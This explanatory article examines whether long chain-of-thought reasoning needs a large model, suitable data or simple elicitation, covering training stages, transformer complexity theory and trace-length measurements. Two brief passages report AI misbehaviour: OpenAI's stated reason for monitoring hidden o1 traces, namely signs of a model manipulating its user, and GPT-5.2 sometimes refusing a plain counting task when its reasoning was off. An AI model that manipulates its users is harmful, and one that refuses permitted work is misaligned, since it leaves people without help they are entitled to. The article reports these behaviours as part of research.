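# Long chain-of-thought reasoning in o1-style models: does it need a large model or only elicitation?

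## What o1-style models do, and three explanations of why it works

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first famous one, o1, in September 2024. *Building Reasoning Models from the Ground Up* (Raschka, 2026) describes almost all current language models as either reasoning models or models with a reasoning mode.

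Researchers still disagree about where the ability to reason at length comes from. It may require a large model, it may depend mainly on the training text, or ordinary models may already have it and need only a small intervention to elicit it. The answer affects who can build such models, since training a large model costs millions of dollars and a small intervention may cost almost nothing.

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. It writes one token at a time, computing each from the text so far, including the tokens it has already written, which it can't delete. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, so a "7B" model has seven billion of them. The parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size and a rough measure of its capacity, meaning what it can compute and store.

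The working that a model writes before its answer is its trace. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5 but not by both. An invented trace might run:

> There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Six numbers are multiples of both, so I subtract those: 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. Let me test that on a smaller range. Up to 15, the same method gives 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. But when I list the numbers, I get 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 12, which is six, not seven. Wait, 15 is a multiple of both, so the question excludes it, and my method still counts it once. I have to subtract the overlap twice: 33 + 20 − 12 = 41. On the small range, 5 + 3 − 2 = 6, which matches the list. The answer is 41.

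A model that stopped at its first total would have answered 47. The model can't erase a mistake, so it has to write the correction afterward, which is one reason traces grow. Real traces are far longer than this example. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mathematical examples the Chinese company DeepSeek used in training its reasoning model R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens. A long trace runs to thousands of tokens and includes checking, backtracking and changes of approach.

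### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, and most of the disagreement is about which stage produces long chain-of-thought reasoning. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because the institute released the data and intermediate versions as well as the finished models. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence.

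Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict each next token in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, largely from web pages and documents. Mid-training then uses 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. A further stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens trains the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue any text but has had no dedicated training as an assistant or a reasoner.

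Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict example answers token by token, and for a reasoning model those examples contain long traces. When another model wrote the examples, the process is called distillation, the model that wrote them is the teacher, and the model learning from them is the student. Olmo 3 is then trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RL for short), in which the model makes its own attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

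Mid-training is the newest and vaguest of these stages. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term to an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2024, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition. Mid-training also makes the term "base model" misleading, because recent base models have often already been trained on reasoning traces. The Olmo 3 team deliberately included traces in mid-training to prepare the model for later stages. Solar Open's developers went much further. Their *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) states that reasoning text accounts for 850 billion of roughly 1,150 billion mid-training tokens, and that about half of this reasoning text is synthetic.

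### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 on 12 September. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning (RL) and with more computation on each answer. OpenAI credited RL with teaching o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck.

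OpenAI published a few sample traces and hid the rest, showing users a model-generated summary instead. It said it might want to monitor the traces, for instance for signs of a model manipulating its user. Monitoring required leaving the traces unaltered, and OpenAI did not want to show users unaltered text. It also cited competitive advantage as a reason. Outsiders could therefore see that long traces worked, but could not study them or learn how large a model they required.

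DeepSeek changed that in January 2025 by releasing R1 with its weights, fully visible traces and an account of the method. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL alone, is more revealing for the present question. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token, and gave it no example traces to imitate. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning before its answer, and based the reward only on a correct result and the right format.

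For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. The training method scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, ignoring the format reward. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 are wrong, none scores higher than the others, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the question. So this kind of training can't start improving the model's answers unless the model already solves some of the problems some of the time.

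Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew steadily longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. In one trace the model breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", then goes back over its algebra. Guo and colleagues present this as behavior that emerged without anybody teaching it. But the use of "wait" rose sharply after step 8,000, and DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt at about step 8,200, so it's hard to say how much of that late change was spontaneous.

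R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand cleaned-up traces, applied RL, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, and applied RL again. These steps made R1 a much better assistant, but its AIME 2024 score of 79.8% was barely above R1-Zero's. DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller models on R1's outputs.

Other developers built reasoning models in different ways. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which was trained on selected traces, and Alibaba's Qwen3, which lets the user switch thinking on and set a budget for it. OpenAI later released open-weight reasoning models called gpt-oss.

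### Three explanations

The first explanation is capacity, meaning that a small model may have too few parameters to keep a long argument consistent, detect mistakes in it and store enough mathematics to try another approach. If that's right, small models should fail however they are trained, and training on the same reasoning traces should help a large model much more than a small one.

DeepSeek's early trials seem to support the view that long chain-of-thought reasoning needs a large model, though the models compared differed in more than size. Guo and colleagues first tried RL on a 7B model and a 16B model. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both fell into repetition as their answers got longer. Models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve, and the team concluded that RL from a base model depends heavily on capacity. But the 32B model, for example, came from the Qwen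 family, which has its own training data. The same paper also reports a partial counterexample. Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 RL updates, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version, though it remained far below R1-Zero.

That result suggests a second explanation, which is the content of pre-training (including mid-training). If this is right, a model trained on plenty of worked mathematics, or on actual traces full of checking and backtracking, should learn long reasoning easily, while a model of the same size trained without such data should struggle.

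This view helps explain R1-Zero, which was trained from a base model with RL alone. Guo and colleagues say that they added no synthetic data to the base model's pre-training, but that its web pages included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model had been trained on a significant volume of reasoning traces before RL began.

Commercial training data is too large and too secret for a clean test, so Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, built their own. They trained models, all with 100 million parameters, on synthetic arithmetic problems written as stories, and varied how often one kind of story appeared in pre-training. When that kind made up 0.1% of the data or less, later RL failed to extend the models' skill to it. At 1%, RL succeeded even on the hardest problems of that kind. The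 problems were far simpler than AIME's, so the 1% figure can't be assumed to hold for real models.

The third explanation is elicitation, meaning that the model already has the ability and a prompt, a few examples or a very small change to the weights brings it out. This explanation makes the boldest predictions of the three. A few hundred traces, far too few to teach a model mathematics, should produce most of the gain, and their form should matter more than their exact content. The cost of the added training is suggestive. DeepSeek put the computing bill for R1-Zero and R1 together at $294,000, while Ettinger and colleagues cite $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3, the model they were built on. Still, a twentieth of the original cost is not trivial, and thousands of RL steps leave room for real learning.

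These explanations needn't compete, because elicitation requires an ability that the model has already learned from its data and had the capacity to hold. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed only the first two tokens of each response from the 7B Olmo 3 base model. Its accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 42% to 78%, about level with a version trained by RL. This elicitation worked because of the model's mid-training data, in which one of the two tokens, "Okay", opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces.

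Eliciting long reasoning from one model is weak evidence that the same method would work on a model a tenth of the size, or on one that was never trained on reasoning traces. To separate the explanations, an experiment has to vary one of the three factors while holding the other two fixed, and few experiments do this.

### Pass@k, AIME and MATH-500

Researchers usually report two scores. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The two can differ widely. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes a programming model that solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt and 77.5% with 100.

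They also gave the standard way of estimating pass@k. Let the model make n attempts at a problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. The estimate is

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only wrong answers, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one right answer. Take n = 10, c = 2 and k = 3. There are 120 ways to pick three attempts from ten and 56 ways to pick three from the eight wrong ones, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Pass@1 is 20%. A tempting shortcut is to treat 20% as the true success rate and compute 1 − 0.8³, which gives 49%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. The formula itself needs independent attempts and an n that is reasonably large relative to k, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points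 out.

Pass@k helps separate whether a model can reach an answer from whether it does so reliably. A base model with a low pass@1 and a high pass@k can reach the answer but rarely does, and much of the dispute over what RL adds is about which of the two measures it changes. A high pass@k can be misleading when k is very large, at least where answers are easy to guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses would include the right one about 12% of the time.

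The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has two papers a year, each with 15 problems. *MARO* (2026) notes that it requires exact numerical answers, which are simple to mark by computer. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems that are easier on average. In DeepSeek's tests, GPT-4o scored 9.3% on AIME 2024 and 74.6% on MATH-500, while R1 scored 79.8% and 97.3%. MATH-500 therefore leaves little room to tell strong models apart.

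AIME leaves more room for improvement than MATH-500 but is much noisier. Each year's two exams have 30 problems in total, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, compared with 0.2 on MATH-500. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed for sampling tokens, and scores varied by 5 to 15 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that two averages of five runs on AIME 2025 can differ by 5 to 10 points. DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts per problem.

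Averaging over repeated attempts removes only the variation between them. Thirty problems are still a small sample of those that could have been set, and a model that would solve half of all such problems could score 9 points higher or lower (one standard error) depending on which thirty were chosen. Two models tested on the same problems share much of this variation, so comparisons within a year are safer than comparisons across years.

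Parts of AIME 2024 are also in pre-training data, and *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of methods for training small models, reports that some models can complete half of the exam's problem statements from memory. Developers do filter their training data, and DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or solution, but Guo and colleagues concede that a paraphrase would get through. This makes it especially hard to tell capacity from content, since a memorized problem raises a small model's score just as well as a large one's.

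## Theory: why a short question can need a long written computation

A one-line question can need thousands of tokens of working. Suppose someone asks a model to start with 3 and repeat three steps a thousand times: square the number, add 1, and take the remainder after dividing by 97.

The values run 3, 10, 4, 17, 96, 2, 5, 26, 95, 5. (At the fourth step, for instance, 17² + 1 is 290, which leaves a remainder of 96.) The ninth step gives 5, which already came up at the sixth. Each value depends only on the one before it, so 5, 26 and 95 repeat forever from the sixth step on. A solver who notices this needs only nine steps and a short division, while one who just follows the instructions needs a thousand steps. Step 1,000 comes 994 steps after step 6, and 994 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so the answer is the value right after 5, which is 26.

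The length of a prompt doesn't determine how much work the problem takes. Changing "a thousand" to "a billion" barely alters the prompt, but the plain method then takes a million times as long, while the cycle method takes no longer than before. The work depends on the method the solver knows and on the numbers. With a modulus near a trillion, a rule like this one typically runs for roughly a million steps before it repeats, so looking for a cycle wouldn't help with a thousand-step question.

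### A fixed number of steps per token

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and it keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer updates every token's list at the same time, using the previous layer's output for that token and the ones before it. After the last layer, the model outputs the next token. A longer prompt adds lists but no layers, so the number of operations that must happen one after another hardly changes.

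A long serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the last, therefore doesn't fit into a single pass through the layers. But the model can write an intermediate result as a token, which the next pass reads in at the first layer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the computation to zero. A model that writes out 10, 4, 17 and so on needs only enough layers for one step of the rule.

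Serial depth grows much more slowly than model size. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models, counting the longest sequence of elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, between one token and the next. The limit is 4,490 for the 1B model and 11,662 for the 27B model, so a model with 27 times the parameters has a limit only 2.6 times as high. One step of the example takes many such operations, so the number of reasoning steps per token is much lower than either figure. The argument applies only to standard transformers. In recurrent designs, which pass hidden numbers from token to token, the depth of unwritten computation grows with the length of the text.

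*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many steps a transformer can carry out in one pass. The researchers trained small transformers on a task that amounts to tracking an object through a series of rotations, with 60 possible orientations. Without a written trace, networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers kept track for only about 8, 30 and 110 rotations, even though training had supplied the correct orientation after every rotation. Four-layer networks that wrote down each orientation solved every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers replaced the finished trace with filler, accuracy fell to chance, 1 in 60.

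They ran a similar test on four reasoning models of 1.5B to 32B parameters, replacing each trace with filler and forcing an immediate answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 percentage points for every model. The models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems, and the largest model solved the most in one pass, but the share of problems that needed the trace didn't shrink with size. All four models had learned to rely on a trace, though, and a model trained to answer directly would probably have lost less accuracy.

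### What a longer trace makes possible

Theorists make this precise by asking which yes-or-no problems a transformer can solve on every input of length n if it may first write t(n) tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, gave the answer for several rates of growth:

- With no written tokens, as earlier work had already shown, a transformer can solve only problems in a small class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, if some of their gates can take a majority vote.
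- With a number of tokens proportional to log n, it gains very little. It still can't decide in general whether a path joins two points in a network of one-way links.
- With a number proportional to n, it can imitate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps track of a fixed number of states.
- With a number that grows as some power of n, it can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

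The results for linear and polynomial numbers of tokens follow from one pair of inclusions, which hold up to logarithmic factors:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

Here TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. CoT(t) is the set that some transformer can solve by writing about t tokens. To prove the left-hand inclusion, Merrill and Sabharwal built a transformer that writes one token per step of the machine and uses attention to recover the contents of the machine's tape from those tokens. The right-hand side contains a square because each new token may attend to all the earlier ones, and a Turing machine simulating the transformer has to go back through them for each new token.

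The result for log n tokens needs a bound on memory instead of time. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that writes t(n) tokens using only about t(n) + log n cells of working memory. If t(n) is about log n, the machine needs only about log n cells, which most researchers believe is too little memory to decide whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links.

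The construction on the left idealizes the transformer somewhat. Numerical precision must grow with the logarithm of the total text length, each attention head must divide its attention equally among the top-scoring positions, no position may attend to itself, and the normalization inside each layer differs slightly from the usual kind. The claim that a transformer can't do these things without a trace also depends on conjectures about complexity classes that most researchers believe but nobody has proved.

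Li and colleagues proved a similar result by a different method, using fewer bits per number. They showed that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed precision can compute anything a Boolean circuit with T gates can, provided it writes T tokens and T grows no faster than a power of the input length n. Their construction uses one token per gate. The numbers that mark each token's position also encode the circuit's wiring, attention retrieves the gate's two inputs, and the model writes the gate's output. Since the wiring differs from one input length to the next, the theorem allows a different network for each length and doesn't show that one model can handle them all.

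Their paper also explains why a very short trace adds little. If the trace is T binary symbols long, only 2ᵀ traces are possible. When T is about log n, there are roughly n possible traces. A network can try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one, so writing the trace gains nothing.

Li and colleagues then trained small transformers on a problem similar to the example, repeated squaring modulo a prime below 1,000. A single layer was enough when the network wrote out each intermediate value. To test whether the extra correct answers seen in training explained this, they gave other networks the same intermediate values as training targets but didn't let them read the values back in. These networks did much worse, especially with few layers. Repeated squaring modulo a prime has a shortcut, because Fermat's little theorem lets a solver shrink the exponent first, so the experiment shows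 that the direct route is hard to learn but not that it is impossible.

A theorem from November 2026 shows that a trace proportional to the input's length is not always enough. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that, for any reasonable length r(n) of at least n and any ε above zero, some problems can be solved with about r(n)^(1+ε) tokens but not with r(n). So some problems solvable with about n^1.01 tokens can't be solved with any fixed multiple of n. Their model of a transformer is close to Merrill and Sabharwal's. Combining that pair of inclusions with the classical theorem that more time solves more problems gives only a crude version of the result, which separates t(n) from t(n)⁹. Le and colleagues closed most of that gap by padding inputs with dummy symbols. Their proof shows that such problems exist but doesn't identify a natural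 one.

One earlier result doesn't depend on conjectures and directly involves the network's width. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024 that a transformer with L layers can't compose L functions in sequence in one pass if the product of its number of heads, head dimension and precision is at most n raised to the power 2^(−4L), where n is the prompt length in tokens. For two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, this threshold is about 1.06. Any real network is far above it, so the theorem shows that a limit exists in principle but doesn't constrain the models people use.

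In all of these results, n is the length of the input and can grow without bound. The results don't rule out that a network has memorized the answer to one fixed question, such as the example with 97. If a prompt gives the number of repetitions in digits, the number of steps can be exponential in the prompt's length, which is too many for a trace of polynomial length unless the solver knows a shortcut.

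### How long the trace has to be

Those constructions show that a certain length is enough. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves how much is necessary, at minimum, for four problems: deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s (parity), multiplying two numbers, finding a median, and deciding whether a path joins two points in a network. In each case, the trace must grow at least in proportion to the input.

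The argument is easiest to follow for parity. Amiri and colleagues assume that each attention head reads only the position with the highest score. They show that part of the input can be fixed so that it captures every head's attention. Each number inside the network then depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c depends on the number of layers and heads but not on the input's length. Fixing a few more bits for each token of the trace determines the whole trace and the answer. If the trace is much shorter than the input, some bits are still free. Flipping any one of them changes the parity but not the model's answer, so a trace that short can't be enough to compute parity.

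The constant c depends on the number of layers and heads, so the proof allows a bigger network to shorten the trace by a constant factor, but the trace must still grow with the input. In the paper's experiments, small transformers trained on parity still succeeded when the trace held only every third partial result. The paper also proves that a trace made only of filler dots would have to grow faster than any power of the input's length.

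For multiplication, the length of the trace also depends on the method. Multiplying two N-digit binary numbers with the method taught in school takes a trace that grows as N². Amiri and colleagues constructed one based on the Fourier transform that grows only as N log N. For 1,000-digit numbers, ignoring constant factors, the faster method takes about ten thousand tokens instead of about a million. A model that had never encountered it would have to write far more to get the same answer.

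These bounds apply to the worst possible input, and attention in real models spreads over many positions. Amiri and colleagues left open whether a more realistic kind of attention would allow much shorter traces that models can also learn in training.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, considered a different limit, on how much information can pass from the earlier part of a text to the later part while the model produces one token. They too found that some tasks need a trace whose length grows in proportion to the input. One is majority, the task of deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s. By contrast, applying a function given as a lookup table k times takes only k tokens, however long the table is. This is the worked example with a table in place of the arithmetic. On the tasks that need a proportionally long trace, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used tokens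 roughly in proportion to the input, and with its reasoning switched off, its accuracy soon fell to the level of guessing.

But a lower bound is only as reliable as the model of a transformer it assumes. Two of the same researchers later helped test seven such theories in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026). Small transformers learned majority without any trace, although the information-limit theory classes it as hard, so that theory can't fully explain why GPT-5.2 needed its trace for the same task.

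### Where the size of the model enters

None of the constructions requires a large network. They fix the number of layers and let the text grow. Taken alone, they suggest that a small model could do what a large one does if it could write enough text.

They also assume that every step is correct. If each of 1,000 steps is right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If the probability per step is 0.9999, the chance is 90%. Two models with these accuracies would differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point on a test of single steps, a difference that hardly any benchmark could detect.

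Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around and ask how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to s. If p is the accuracy of a single step, the answer is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If every step must be correct and errors are independent, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps at a per-step accuracy of 0.99, 693 at 0.999 and 6,931 at 0.9999. Each tenfold cut in the error rate allows about ten times as many steps. If extra parameters make single steps even slightly more reliable, a large model could have a big advantage on long traces that is very hard to detect on questions needing only a few steps.

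However, knowing a better method can make up for a lot of unreliability. A solver who looks for the cycle needs nine correct steps. At an accuracy of 0.99 per step, all nine are right 91% of the time, leaving aside the final division. The plain method would need an error rate a hundred times lower to do about as well. When a model fails at a long calculation, the cause may therefore be a lack of capacity or a method missing from its training data.

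The formula assumes that errors are independent, that accuracy stays constant, and that errors are never corrected. The example doesn't fit the first assumption well, because after step 6 the plain method only repeats the same three calculations, and a model that can do them once can probably do them again. A few errors are also harmless. For example, writing 1 instead of 96 still gives 2 at the next step, because 96 is one less than 97, so its square leaves the same remainder as 1² when divided by 97.

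Accuracy doesn't stay constant either. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a supplied list, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They planted errors in the record of earlier turns, and the more errors it contained, the more new ones the models made. Larger models kept going for more steps, but earlier mistakes still made them less accurate. Models trained to think before answering didn't show this effect. The formula is therefore too optimistic for ordinary models and can be far too pessimistic for models that correct themselves.

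### Checking and going back

Up to a point, a model can make up for lower accuracy by writing more. Suppose it checks each step, catches nine errors out of ten and redoes those steps. The error rate per step falls from 0.001 to about 0.0001, and the chance of finishing 1,000 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. A model with one-tenth the original error rate would do as well without checking. If a check takes as many tokens as the step itself, checking makes the trace about twice as long.

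Checking a step only helps if the check doesn't fail in the same places as the original step. A model that has learned a wrong value for 26² will get the same wrong value when it repeats the calculation. Sampling a step several times helps when the errors vary. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a language model working through MD5 over 196 steps. MD5 is a checksum algorithm in which each step needs the exact result of the last. To make the arithmetic reliable, the researchers had the model repeat each basic operation and used the answer the repetitions agreed on.

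Going back matters most when single steps are unreliable. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 steps and each step is correct with probability 0.99. A solver who checks only at the end and restarts after any error needs about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million steps. A solver who checks after every ten steps and returns to the last good point after an error needs about 1,100 steps. Both figures assume that checks are free and never wrong. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a general version of this result, in which an early error raises the risk at every later position until the next check, or until the end if there are no checks.

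Real checkers are often wrong. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) proved in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that small errors in a checker can add up over a long text if the model uses it only to filter each next step. In one of their examples, the checker's scores lag one step behind, so they can't help choose the next token but can still show that the last one was bad. Their algorithm backtracks with some probability at each point, and they proved that for a broad class of checker errors, its results don't get worse as the text gets longer.

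How far back to go matters too, because the mistake often comes before the point where it shows. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) reports that resampling from places where a trained model tended to go wrong gave a correct completion 33% of the time. Going back one token first raised this to 37%, and going back eight raised it to 79%.

These methods delete the bad tokens, which a reasoning model can't do. When it writes "wait" and starts again from an earlier value, the wrong value stays in the text, and the model has to pick out the corrected one at every later step. Some problems also have no quick check. Substituting a proposed solution into an equation is an easy test, but confirming the thousandth value in the example requires calculating it again or finding the cycle.

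### Whether training finds the weights

Researchers proved the theorems about what a trace makes possible by choosing weights by hand, so the theorems show that suitable weights exist. They don't show that training would produce those weights, or that a 1B model would carry out each step with 99.99% accuracy rather than 99%.

When Altabaa and colleagues compared their seven theories with trained transformers, predictions that a task is hard were much more reliable than predictions that it is easy. The clearest case is parity, which hand-built weights can solve in one pass, but the transformers they trained couldn't even fit their own training examples. The seven theories cover only a single pass without a written trace, but any hand-built construction raises the same doubt about whether training would find it.

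The problem remains even when networks write traces. He and colleagues trained some networks to write down only some of the orientations in the rotation task, so each token had to cover several rotations. All of these networks stayed at chance, even though a four-layer network can follow about 30 rotations in one pass. Too little depth can't explain that failure, so training probably missed a solution that existed.

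A more encouraging result concerns depth-first search, which follows one path to a dead end and then backs up to the last junction. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), an idealized form of gradient training provably teaches a two-layer transformer to do this, and the transformer can then search graphs it has never seen. So at least this simple kind of backtracking doesn't need a deep network or weights set by hand.

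Even a model that can carry out every step may not do so. Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to count the 1s in a string one by one. It often refused or jumped straight to a wrong total. With internal reasoning on, it solved the same problems almost perfectly, and the number of tokens it used suggests that it was counting. Since the model was the same in both modes, its size can't explain the failures.

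## Measurements: how long traces are and what the length does

Traces have become much longer since 2024. DeepSeek reported that R1-0528, its May 2025 update of R1, averaged 23,000 tokens per AIME question, up from 12,000, and that accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 70% to 87.5%. DeepSeek attributed the gain to deeper thinking, but VentureBeat reported that the company had also used more computation and better algorithms in post-training, so the update changed more than trace length.

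Newer models write even more on hard mathematics. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) gives average output per problem, in thousands of tokens, at four levels of difficulty:

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.8 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 54.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 56.1 | 67.9 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.2 | 53.7 | 60.6 | 64.1 |
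| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 24.3 | 22.1 | 19.9 |

Sixty thousand tokens is roughly the length of a short novel. Gemini 3.1 Pro produces less than half as many tokens as the other three models on the same problems, so length depends on the model as well as the problem.

Models generally write more when a problem is harder, at least while they have some chance of solving it. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on puzzles ranging from trivial to hard for humans. The models' average lengths rose from 4,000–11,000 tokens on the trivial puzzles to 20,000–61,000 on the hardest. Accuracy still fell, from 83.8% to 5.7% for GPT-5 and to 1% or less for the other three.

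In the table, by contrast, Kimi K2.6 was the only model whose traces were longest at level 3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote less at each higher level. Level 0 contains calibration problems, some of which the models solve, while they rarely solve anything at levels 1 to 3. Among failed attempts alone, Claude Opus 4.6's average fell from 101,700 tokens at level 0 to 73,900 at level 3. Models also changed strategy more often per thousand tokens on the harder problems, which suggests they gave up on each approach sooner.

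### Why longer traces are often worse

Models write longer traces on harder problems, but that doesn't show that longer traces cause better answers. Even if they do, the model may not need all of the length. Comparing long traces with short ones supports only the first of these three claims, and the other two each need different evidence.

In the puzzle experiments, longer traces were associated with lower accuracy. Harder puzzles make models write more and fail more, so the correlation doesn't show that the extra tokens reduced accuracy. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the four models at every difficulty and used the fewest tokens, but it differs from the others in much more than trace length.

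Comparing several attempts by one model at the same problem removes both of those differences. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, did this with s1-32B, a model they made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 traces. They sampled attempts at each AIME 2024 problem until one was under a length limit, then repeated the experiment with looser limits. Accuracy fell as the limit rose. On one problem, the attempt under 4,000 tokens went straight to the right approach, while the attempt under 8,000 backtracked a lot and got the answer wrong. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that short attempts tend to be those that started on the right track. If so, the extra length is a result of the model's difficulty with the problem, not the cause of it.

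Keeping only the short attempts isn't a practical way to raise accuracy, either. At the tightest limit, 3,500 tokens, the model needed an average of 655 attempts to produce one that fit.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares the length of each attempt with the average length of correct attempts at the same question. Accuracy stayed high on easy questions at almost any length, and low on the hardest questions at any length. On questions the model could solve only some of the time, accuracy peaked close to the average length of a correct attempt, or slightly below it, and fell on both sides. Very short attempts may have skipped necessary steps, and very long ones may have gone wrong early, but the comparison is observational and can't establish either cause.

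### Budget forcing

To measure the effect of trace length, an experimenter has to vary it while keeping the model and the problem the same. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced a simple way to do this, called budget forcing. A reasoning model generates a special token between its trace and its answer, and budget forcing controls when that token appears.

To make a trace longer:

1. The model writes its trace until it is about to produce the end-of-thinking token.
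2. The software running the model blocks that token and adds the word "Wait" to the trace.
3. The model treats "Wait" as part of its own text and continues from there, often by checking what it has written.
4. The software repeats this as many times as the experimenter chooses, then lets the model finish.

To shorten a trace, the software inserts the end-of-thinking token once the trace reaches a limit. It can also add "Final Answer:", and the model then gives its best answer so far.

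In one example, s1-32B counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop. After the software adds "Wait", the model rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

On AIME 2024, budget forcing raised s1-32B's accuracy from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 correct answers to 17. Muennighoff and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token, which removes the randomness of sampling, but a gain of two problems is still small. The gains flattened out at about six extensions, and blocking the end of the trace too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

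Extending the trace twice with "Wait" gave 53.3% on AIME, one more problem than without extensions, while "Hmm" and "Alternatively" gave no improvement. On MATH-500, "Wait" and "Hmm" left accuracy at 93.0%, and extending the trace without adding a word lowered it to 90.2%, a loss of 14 problems. So extra tokens alone don't improve accuracy, much as some openings make a base model's answers longer but no better.

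Asking s1-32B for a particular length worked badly. When the prompt set a limit in tokens, the model often didn't keep to it because it couldn't reliably count tokens. When the prompt set a number of steps, the model wrote longer steps if asked for fewer and shorter steps if asked for more, so the total length hardly changed.

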